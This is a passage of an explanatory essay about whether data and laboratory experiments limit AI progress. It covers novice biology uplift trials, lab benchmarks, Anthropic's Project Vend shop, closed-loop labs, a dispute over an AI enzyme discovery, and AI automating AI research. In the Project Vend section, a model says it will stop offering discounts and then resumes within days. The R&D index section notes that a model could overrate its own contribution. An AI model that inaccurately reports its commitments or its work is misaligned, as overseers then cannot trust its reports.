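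Screws also go in slightly crooked and pull the brackets out of line, so the builder should drill guide holes first. A builder who learns this too late has to move each bracket an inch or so, because a new screw follows the old hole.

A model can now learn all of this from Salvatier's essay. But no essay contains the shape of the particular board on the workbench, which the builder gets by drawing a pencil line. So written records leave out general facts, which someone could add to the training data, and particular facts, which someone has to observe on the spot. To get the particular facts, the model needs a camera, a sensor or a person who will answer its questions.

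In *Does Reality Have a Surprising Lack of Detail?*, Rao questions how much information all this detail holds. He suggests that one intricate animation may contain no more information than the code that generates it, which fits in a tweet. Some of the carpentry detail also follows from simpler facts. A reasoner who knows that wood shrinks unevenly as it dries could work out that boards warp, even if no carpenter had ever mentioned it.

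### Beginners in a laboratory

Biology laboratories are a good place to test how much tacit knowledge matters. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that delicate procedures depend on muscle memory and sense memory, which people learn from mentors, not reading. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) also points to the many small decisions and repairs that never appear in a paper's methods section. If lack of this knowledge is the main obstacle for beginners, a chatbot trained mostly on text shouldn't help them much.

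Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people in the summer of 2025. Most were science undergraduates who scored very low on a survey of laboratory experience, according to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial. Participants worked without a teacher on five tasks that together modelled the making of a virus, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

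The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of finding a statistically significant effect if AI doubled the odds of success.

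The researchers then combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of beginners would complete a task with the internet alone, this estimate implies that 28% would complete it with AI, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 52%. The trial therefore makes a very large benefit unlikely but is consistent with a moderate benefit or a small harm. The group with AI got further through the work, with more people reaching 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

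Between the second week and the last, participants who had AI models became less convinced that the models helped, while those without them became more convinced that the models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

These results may be weaker evidence than they seem that laboratory skill can't come from text. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, and found that many participants had failed before they needed any hands-on skill. One task was to join pieces of DNA. Participants first had to choose the right pieces from a collection and a suitable method for joining them, which they could do entirely on a computer.

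Of the 60 people with AI who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having requested the right ones. Many of those 56 had requested both right and wrong pieces, then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, 27 of the 60 were using the wrong pieces, and another four had the right pieces but the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 did. The success rate for the hands-on work is therefore 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

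The higher figure may overstate the beginners' practical skill, since people who chose well may also have been more careful in the lab. And 17 people failed even with the right pieces and method, so practical skill still mattered. But much of the failure came from bad advice on a problem that required no manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. Better advice might help more beginners succeed, but only another trial could confirm that.

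### Missing facts, poor perception and bad reasoning

A model may fail at a practical task because its training data lacked a necessary fact, because it misperceived the situation (for example, by misreading a photograph), or because it reasoned badly despite having everything it needed. Only the first of these is a shortage of data about the world.

Researchers can often tell these causes apart by changing what they give the model. If it succeeds once they supply a particular fact, it probably lacked that fact. If it succeeds when an accurate written description replaces the photograph, the problem was perception. If it still fails with both the facts and the description, the problem is its reasoning.

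Reed mentions that a model able to outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam can still consistently lose at noughts and crosses, which he takes as a sign that models are good only at what they have practised. A missing fact can't explain the losses, because the game's rules and best strategy are widely available online.

In November 2026, OpenAI published BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 tasks on routine laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that earlier tests often used charts and images selected for scientific papers, whereas everyday work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. OpenAI and Ligo, a company that designs enzymes, took the tasks from real experiments, according to DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026). GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available marks, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol earned 43.8%.

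Two of Astra's mistakes had different causes. When it counted bacterial colonies on a plate, it missed some real ones and counted some empty spots, and its total was about 12% too high. This was an error of perception that a biology textbook wouldn't have prevented. The other mistake was an error of interpretation. Astra correctly distinguished two patterns of bands in an image but matched them to the wrong samples, so it picked the wrong colony.

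DeepTech also describes a test in an automated laboratory in which Claude repeated an old recipe, got a different result and realised that the equipment had changed. But it kept mixing measurements from before and after the change until the final round.

Choosing what to do next seems harder for models than understanding what has already happened. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) consists of 20 tasks built from the private records of real laboratories. In each, an AI agent receives everything the scientists had at a particular moment and proposes the next step, which the researchers compare with what the laboratory decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments, and one-sentence hints showed that they already had the knowledge they needed but had failed to see that it mattered.

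LabBench is a small test from the company Gamow Labs, and each agent tried each task only once. The scoring may also be too strict, since a step the laboratory didn't take could have worked just as well.

### A model that ran a shop

Project Vend tested a model on a job that people usually learn by doing. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers through the office's messaging system, while people did the physical work.

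An AI model that ran a small shop at Anthropic lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for about $15, and the model only said it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost because it hadn't checked the price. It also offered Anthropic's employees a discount, although they made up nearly all of its customers. When someone pointed this out, it said it would stop, but it was offering discounts again within days.

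The model didn't need more data about the world to avoid these mistakes. It had the customer's offer of $100 for the drinks and could have looked up their $15 cost, which was enough information to work out that the sale was worth making.

In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer versions of Claude ran the shop with better tools for tracking stock and costs. They also had to check prices and delivery times before quoting a customer. Weeks with a loss mostly disappeared, but the models still made some naive decisions. They were willing to sign a contract to buy onions later at a fixed price until someone mentioned that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures. The law is public, so this was probably another failure to use available knowledge.

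Agents make similar mistakes with office work and errands. ShellBench tests them on such tasks using emails, calendars, receipts and chats. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that in one task, they overlooked the need to collect a child from school in 79.5% of cases. The agents had plenty of information, so the more likely problem is that they didn't pick out the part that mattered.

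Reed could fairly reply that practice teaches this kind of judgement. A shopkeeper who has lost money on discounts remembers it the next time a customer asks for one. A model might learn the same lesson from records of thousands of shops, including their profits, even though every fact in the lesson was already in its training data. So more data might still help when a model reasons badly, but there may be other remedies. In Project Vend, much of the improvement came from a better model, better tools and a rule about checking prices.

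### What manuals, videos and instruments already record

Much practical detail is recorded somewhere. One task in the laboratory trial was to keep human cells alive and growing, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. Yet 55.3% of the group with only the internet succeeded. With AI, 68.8% did, a difference that chance could explain. The participants' preference for YouTube may be one reason so many managed without a teacher. A video can show how fast to move a pipette and what healthy cells look like, which a written protocol usually doesn't.

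Revill and Jefferson (2023) argue that information technology has partly eroded some kinds of tacit knowledge. Video still misses details such as how hard a person is pressing, but a force sensor in a glove or a robot's gripper could record that. Laboratory instruments already log much of what people do with them. Records of real decisions also exist, as in the archives behind LabBench, though they are unlikely to be on the open internet.

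Newer models also get more out of such material. GPT-6 Astra's gain over GPT-5.6 Sol on BioBasicsBench could have come from new data, sharper perception or better reasoning, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* reports a similar jump on 99 problems from published medicinal chemistry. GPT-5.6 Sol earned 58.2% of the marks, GPT-6 Astra 83.3% and GPT-6.2 Astra 84.5%.

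GPT-6 Astra was best at reconstructing molecules from drawings and explaining experimental evidence, and worse at choosing compounds and predicting measured values. One problem concerns three related compounds that block a protein involved in cancer. The model is given earlier results and has to predict how strongly each compound blocks the protein in cells, how easily it crosses a cell barrier and how quickly liver enzymes break it down. In the real experiments, one compound worked at a lower concentration, while another crossed the barrier more easily and lasted longer.

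A better model may come closer to those measurements by finding patterns in similar compounds. But OpenAI could check the predictions only because chemists had already made and tested the compounds.

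## Laboratory experiments as the source of new facts

A chemist who makes and tests a new compound learns something that couldn't have been learned from reading alone. AI companies want their models to take part in this work. The most ambitious version is a closed-loop laboratory, in which software chooses the experiments, machines run them and the results guide the next choice.

*Genesis* (2024), a paper on automating biology, describes a system that proposes hypotheses to explain what biologists have observed, designs experiments to test them, runs the experiments with robots, uses the results to update the probability of each hypothesis, and then repeats the cycle. The update is the same calculation that the flat-Earth believers needed after the traveller's reading.

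Such laboratories predate ChatGPT and similar language models. The same research group had earlier built Eve, which searched for drugs, and Adam, which worked out roles of yeast enzymes that biologists hadn't been able to determine. The group calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own.

### One cycle in a yeast laboratory

Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden have built a system that includes a language model. *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*, from The Brighter Side of News, describes how it works.

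The hypotheses came from existing knowledge. The researchers assembled about 60,000 recorded relationships in yeast biology, and a program searched them for logical rules, producing 735 small logic programs. Combining these with measurements of the chemicals inside yeast cells gave 1,933 candidate hypotheses about 16 amino acids.

The language model then helped design experiments that the laboratory could carry out, and translated them into instructions for the machines. The researchers chose to test hypotheses about five of the amino acids (glutamate, arginine, proline, glutamine and lysine), so most of the 1,933 hypotheses remained untested.

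Robots moved the liquids, grew the yeast and took samples. The yeast grew with a harmful chemical and extra amounts of an amino acid. The machines tracked its growth, and at the end a mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules partly by their mass, recorded what the cells contained.

One hypothesis was that glutamate would protect yeast from formic acid, but the results didn't support the predicted mechanism. The researchers fed the new measurements back into the system, which ranked chemicals that might better explain resistance. The ranking pointed to aminoadipate, which cells produce when they process lysine. In the next experiment, yeast exposed to formic acid grew about 7% better for each extra millimole of aminoadipate per litre. The researchers say nobody had shown this effect before.

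Other results differed from what the system expected. It had predicted that arginine would rescue yeast from lithium, but arginine didn't. When the yeast received caffeine and arginine together, it grew worse than their separate effects implied. Suppose caffeine alone cuts growth to 60% of normal and arginine alone cuts it to 90%. If the two act independently, growth should fall to 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%. Anything lower suggests that they interact. Glutamate made yeast more sensitive to a chemical called spermine, but contrary to the system's prediction, glutamate didn't build up inside the cells, so something the cells made from it may have caused the sensitivity.

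The system stored failures along with successes, which later made one experiment unnecessary. It proposed that proline would help against formic acid, then found that the laboratory had already measured this when using proline as a comparison in another test. The stored data contradicted the idea, so the system ranked it lower.

These were simple chemical interactions in one of the best-studied organisms. People chose the subject, set the safety limits, carried sample plates between machines and refilled the supplies.

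### Steps that still need people

Software now handles much of the work before and after an experiment. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude Opus 5 analyzed a contract laboratory's raw files from two instruments that chemists use to check a compound's identity and purity. It finished the two analyses in 23 and 19 minutes and calculated a purity of 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%.

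Doing the experiment is harder to automate. Ashu Singhal, a co-founder of the laboratory software company Benchling, told R&D World that about a third of experiments are so repetitive that a company should automate them in its own laboratory, another third make sense to send to an outside firm, and the rest are one-off experiments that may never repay the cost of automation. Benchling has a commercial interest in this view, but the outside evidence is similar. In a survey by the Pistoia Alliance, a non-profit life sciences group, only 1% of professionals reported that AI was valuable in the wet lab, where people handle chemicals and living material.

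In Benchling's own system, the AI designs the method and writes instructions, then waits for a person to do the experiment and resumes when the data come back. Singhal compares this to a coding agent waiting for software tests to run. Unlike most software tests, however, a laboratory experiment can take weeks or destroy the sample.

The chief executive of Medra, a robotics company, says its systems can operate more than 75% of the instruments that scientists already use. But an experiment usually needs several instruments. If an experiment needed six, and the systems had an independent 75% chance of being able to operate each one, they could operate all six only about 18% of the time (0.75⁶).

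In Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, James Zou, a Stanford data scientist who builds virtual laboratories, says automated laboratories can still do only limited kinds of experiment, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, is more pessimistic. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he thinks robots aren't close to doing the fiddly one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct.

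### Drug candidates and cheaper proteins

People do the laboratory work for Google's Co-Scientist, a group of AI agents that propose and criticise research ideas. Google asked it for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. It suggested 30 candidates, experts picked five to test on leukaemia cells, and three showed some positive results. Nature has published the Co-Scientist paper, according to Google's *Gemini for Science*.

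Three successes in five tests are consistent with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%. Because experts helped select the drugs, it is also hard to tell how much the model contributed to the successes. Both the model and the experts had selected all five drugs for testing, and only the experiments showed which two to drop.

Robin, a system from the non-profit FutureHouse, used results from one round of experiments to plan the next. It looked for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and suggested helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris. Researchers tested its candidate drugs on such cells and gave Robin the data. It then proposed an experiment to find out which genes were responding, which revealed extra activity in ABCA1, the gene for a pump that removes fats from cells. Robin had predicted that the drugs would help the cells,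 but the connection with ABCA1 came from the measurements. Its best candidate was ripasudil, which doctors already use to treat glaucoma, but tests on cells can't show whether the drug would preserve patients' sight.

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory and set it the goal of making a protein more cheaply, using machinery extracted from cells instead of living cells. This method uses a mixture of many ingredients, which affect one another in ways that are hard to predict. Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures, and OpenAI reported a 40% cut in the cost of production. The model could suggest promising mixtures, but the robots had to test each one to measure how much protein it made.

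This task suited a closed loop unusually well because every test used the same small plates and measurement, which puts it in Singhal's repetitive third. The companies demonstrated the saving on one protein, and people still had to help with the reagents.

### The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme system

Anthropic opened a biology laboratory in 2026. That September, it announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system. Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years.

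The system includes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes how Anthropic had Claude search a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins for interesting examples. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. They collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, chose about 3,500 systems to examine and narrowed these to 20, according to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*.

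One Claude agent was examining the DNA next to an enzyme gene from a jumbo phage, an unusually large virus that infects bacteria. It found a pattern about 200 letters long that repeated many times. Goel (2026) points out in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that the enzyme was already known, so Claude's apparent contribution was to identify the repeats and a neighbouring gene as part of the same system. Anthropic calls such systems ARTs.

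To find out whether the repeated DNA does anything, Anthropic's scientists used data from a 2022 experiment in which other researchers had recorded the RNA produced while a phage infected bacteria. The repeats had produced many small RNA molecules. The scientists then put the repeats into the bacterium *E. coli* and saw small RNAs again. But according to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*, they haven't shown that the enzyme works or that it uses those RNAs.

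Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022. He and his colleagues say they identified the repeats more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, with help from the same 2022 data. They hadn't published the finding, but had shared drafts and analyses with Claude while using it for their work. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that journalists reviewed messages and other records that seem to show Claude was extensively involved in the research.

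Mestre worries that Anthropic trained later models on this material. Anthropic says it didn't train Claude on any users' conversations and that its biology team can't see them. Mestre accepts that he can't show his work was taken. He told reporters he now thinks it more likely that Anthropic's scientists, who are experts in the field, guided the search more than the word "autonomous" suggests.

Yoon and colleagues say records of the agents' work show Claude finding the repeats by reading the DNA directly. They also identified signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence that the model could notice the pattern, but it doesn't rule out a hint about where to look. The exact prompts would help settle how much people guided the agents, but Anthropic hadn't published them when The Irish Times' article appeared. To test whether leaked research helped, someone could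 repeat the search with a model trained before Mestre's group shared its findings.

Even if Claude found everything independently, it used measurements that other people had made. The same is true of at least part of Mestre's work. The 2022 researchers recorded the important RNA without studying this system, much as earlier researchers had published facts about fish oil and Raynaud's without noticing the connection between them. So the case supports the view that existing data contain undiscovered findings. Nobody yet knows what the enzyme does. Reading more DNA may produce better guesses, but someone will have to test them.

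### More hypotheses than anyone can test

If AI can read 200,000 enzyme records in a day, it can also propose experiments far faster than a laboratory can run them. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, a list of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models and a survey of more than 600 scientists. The work came from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, a research group that studies computing and the economy.

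The scientists said AI saved them nearly 7 hours a week on average, and they put most of that time into more research. But 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years, and 41% reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

Among scientists who saved time by using AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output, according to Hall. For someone who saves 7 hours, that is more than an hour and three-quarters. Checking may mean reading a proof in mathematics, but for a predicted protein function it can mean doing the experiment.

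The survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and it relied on their own estimates. It also can't show that AI caused the backlogs, because a laboratory that lost a technician would report one too. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the researchers hadn't measured the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth considering.

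The number of discoveries a laboratory makes depends on how many hypotheses it can test and how often those turn out to be right. Suppose it can test ten a month, and one in ten is right. It will average one discovery a month whether its scientists think of 12 hypotheses or 300. If AI helps them choose hypotheses that are right one time in five, the laboratory will average two. A longer list helps only by giving them more to choose from.

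A laboratory that tested only ideas that were almost certain to be right would usually succeed but learn very little. A test with a 95% chance of success provides about 0.29 bits of information on average, compared with 1 bit for a test with a 50% chance. About half of the scientists said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. Anthropic says most of the recent discoveries have come in areas where verification is relatively fast, such as mathematics, which also suggests that checking matters a great deal.

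### How much experiments limit the speed of research

Suppose experiments take up a share f of a project's time, and AI does everything else s times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of:

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

If a 10-month project includes 3 months of experiments, f is 0.3. If AI does the other 7 months of work 100 times faster, that work takes about two days and the whole project takes just over 3 months, a speed-up of about 3.3 times. Even an infinitely fast AI would barely improve on that, because the 3 months of experiments would remain.

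| Share of time spent on experiments | Speed-up if the rest is 10 times faster | Speed-up if the rest is 100 times faster | Speed-up if the rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The formula assumes that experiments take as long as before, but a better researcher might do fewer of them or do more at once. If that makes the experimental part e times faster, the speed-up becomes 1 / (f/e + (1 − f)/s). With e = 5 and the other figures unchanged, it rises from 3.3 to about 15.

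*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that AI can improve the next experiment even when physical work limits the pace of research, because it can compare hypotheses with far more past results than one person could. The yeast system did this on a small scale when it found the old proline data.

Clever design can reduce the number of tests much further. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 compounds kills a bacterium. A laboratory could test each compound separately, or it could number them from 0 to 1,023 in ten-digit binary and prepare ten mixtures. The first mixture contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second contains every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. If a mixture kills the bacterium, the matching digit of the effective compound's number is 1. Otherwise, it is 0. The laboratory can run all ten tests at the same time and identify the compound from the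 results.

No reasoner could guarantee finding the answer with fewer than ten such tests, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish only 512 possibilities. The design also assumes that the compounds don't interfere with one another and that every result is correct. Biological experiments rarely meet these conditions. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026) describes biological tests as slow, costly and only partly informative.

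In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve before making an optimistic case for AI. Cells, animals and machines work at their own speed. Some questions can't be answered without more data. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Laws, habits and people's unwillingness to change slow progress. Nothing can break the laws of physics. Amodei expects AI to overcome many of these limits over time, for example by inventing better instruments and experiments. He predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years.

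That would be a tenfold speed-up. To reach it in the 10-month project, with everything else 100 times faster, the 3 months of experiments would have to be cut to about 4 weeks. This seems possible if most of that time went on repeated attempts or waiting for equipment, but better planning wouldn't shorten a single experiment that takes 3 months.

Amodei also argues that many clinical trials are slow because the drugs barely work, which makes their effects hard to detect. The statistics support him, since a trial comparing two groups typically needs about 16/d² patients per group, where d is the drug's average effect divided by the normal spread between patients. That is about 400 patients per group for a weak drug with d = 0.2 and about 25 for a strong one with d = 0.8.

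A smaller trial can recruit its participants faster, but the disease still takes as long to develop. If a drug is meant to prevent an illness that takes ten years to appear, researchers need to wait ten years or find an early sign, such as a substance in the blood, that predicts who will fall ill. AI might find a promising sign in records of past patients. Researchers would still need evidence that changing it with the new drug prevents the illness, and if the drug is the first of its kind, those records wouldn't contain that evidence.

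## AI research as a source of its own data

An AI company can often test a change to its training method in hours or days, because it has the computers, the models and the records of earlier attempts, whereas a drug company may wait years to find out whether a treatment works. Forethought's case that AI could improve itself very quickly inside a data centre relies on this fast, in-house testing. If a model is weak at some part of AI research, the company can study its failures in real research, work out what caused them and write training tasks that target the weakness.

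### How the loop works

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn more if its training data came in a different order. She trains one small model in the usual order and another in the new order, then counts the errors each makes on text that neither was trained on. If the new order leads to fewer errors, she repeats the comparison with larger models, and if the advantage holds, the company adopts the new order for its next main training run. If the new order does worse, she drops it. Either way, the company has a record of what she tried and how it turned out, and it can use such records to train later models to do research.

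One comparison often isn't enough. Models start with random weights, so two runs of the same method give slightly different results. If the error rate of identical runs has a standard deviation of σ, and she does n runs of each method, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is:

σ × √(2/n)

Suppose σ is 0.5 percentage points and the new order cuts errors by 0.5 points. With one run of each method, the standard error of the difference is 0.7 points, so luck could easily hide the gain. With 16 runs of each, it falls below 0.2 points and the gain is clear. A biologist might need months for 32 experiments, but the researcher can do all 32 runs at once if she has enough chips. The supply of chips is a separate limit on the pace of research.

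A training run is a calculation whose result follows from the program, the data and the starting weights, so a reasoner with unlimited computing power could work it out in advance. Researchers know of no shortcut and have to do the run to find out. In practice, it works like an experiment, except that the ground truth is inside the data centre. But researchers learn only what they chose to measure. They may learn how many errors the model makes on unseen text, but not whether a hospital would find it useful.

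A real improvement takes more steps than this example suggests. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), researchers design the change, write tests for it, build the software to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and add the ideas that work to a main run. A failure at any step can delay all the others.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that most AI progress comes from routine work. Ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart. In between, researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If that is right, AI could greatly speed up AI research without ever having an idea as important as the transformer.

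### How well models do the research

Anthropic tests each new model on a small version of this loop. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make that code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

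Anthropic warns against treating this as a 52-fold speed-up of real training, since the gain depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The comparison between models is more informative, because they all started from the same code. The task is also easy to judge, because timing the code shows which version is faster and people had already chosen speed as the goal.

A harder test gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The floor was the weak supervisor's own score, and the ceiling was the strong model's score after training on correct answers. Anthropic measured how much of the gap each team recovered:

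(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For example, if the floor is 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a score of 70% recovers half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% over 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment themselves.

But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models, which is a serious weakness for a loop that depends on cheap tests with small models. The agents worked about ten times as many hours as two people normally do in a week, so the comparison doesn't show that they achieved more per hour. It does show that a company can buy a lot of competent research for a few weeks of a researcher's salary.

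Anthropic has also used its records to test research judgement. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's idea better 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64%.

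These were moments when the person had room to do better. At 127 other moments, when the person's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Claude may be more useful for catching researchers' mistakes than for improving on their good decisions. The test is still a good example of a company learning from its own data, because nobody outside Anthropic had to supply any.

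### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which Epoch AI developed. At AL0, the lowest level, AI plays no part in a task. At AL3, it can do large portions of the task under close direction. At AL4, where it "leads", it can complete most of the task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, it works with no person involved.

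Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3, and none of the areas that Anthropic measured had reached AL5. The increase in work led by Claude may look more sudden than it was. If many tasks were just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have raised them all to AL4.

Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. A model that overrates its own contribution would inflate the index.

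OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had worked fewer total hours than the people.

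Hours of running time don't measure how much the agents achieved. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's supply of computing power had also grown, so the increase wasn't due to the agents alone.

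The companies reported these figures themselves. In both accounts, AI does more of the work while people decide what the work should be. The figures don't measure how much faster the models are improving as a result.

### Has progress sped up?

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about 4 times as much, though Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, is more sceptical of such surveys, and its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites METR research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar questions.

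Even accurate answers wouldn't measure how much faster the whole company works, because the slowest steps limit the gain, as they do in laboratory research. If AI makes half of a project's work 12 times faster, but the other half, spent waiting for training runs and decisions, takes as long as before, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times faster. This is already a problem at Anthropic, where engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it.

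In August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

The best outside estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving came from METR on 5 November, after it had spent eleven weeks at the company with access to staff and to data on training, computing and unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that the models were improving nearly twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR thinks the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3.

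METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it considers this figure very uncertain. If the pace rose by 90% and AI caused 80% of that rise, AI alone would have brought the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. This fits Anthropic's statement in August that AI had not yet doubled its speed. Employees had claimed in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

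Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other companies how to go faster. He promised a report with the company's own analysis.

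METR gives two reasons why its estimate may be too high. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate how much the models have improved. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the period METR used for comparison.

METR's estimate is also surprisingly high compared with Forethought's rough calculation for the point at which an AI company would make as much progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. If people and AIs together then do ten times as much thinking as people alone did, and half of software progress depends on thinking rather than computing power, software progress speeds up by 10^0.5, or about 3 times. AI progress as a whole, which also depends on hardware, speeds up by about 2 times. METR found almost as large a speedup at a company whose researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant. Either Forethought's estimate is too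 low or the benchmarks overstate the gain.

METR also looked for anything that might stop the acceleration, and found no evidence that a lack of data, computing power or new algorithms would slow it substantially over the next 12 months. But its view of these limits changed several times during the study, and it says it isn't confident in this conclusion. Forethought thinks a lack of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research, depending on how well skills learned through reinforcement learning carry over to new tasks. Once AI has taken over the research and moved beyond what people know, Forethought expects two further data problems, but only a fairly minor slowdown from them.

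### New methods without textbooks

A model can use the transformer well because people have written so much about it. The model's training data includes millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use the design in different ways, and the original paper is a tiny part of that material. Forethought thinks AI will first match human researchers by relying heavily on such writing.

If AI then invents something better than the transformer, there will be no tutorials about it, only some code and a few papers by the AI that invented it. Because AI systems still need far more examples than people do to learn a skill, the next model may understand the new method less well than it understands the transformer. It could then be a worse researcher than its predecessor, at least until the company makes up for the missing material. Forethought calls this setback the paradigm tax. A company could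 avoid it by staying with methods that people have already explained, but it would lose the benefit of the new ones.

AI systems could write the missing tutorials and examples themselves, by the million if necessary. Developers could also improve how models learn so that they need fewer examples. Forethought accepts that models often learn less well from AI-written text than from human writing. But AI research has an advantage over most other fields because a computer can run the example programs and discard those that fail, while a million explanations of a new kind of surgery could not be checked as easily.

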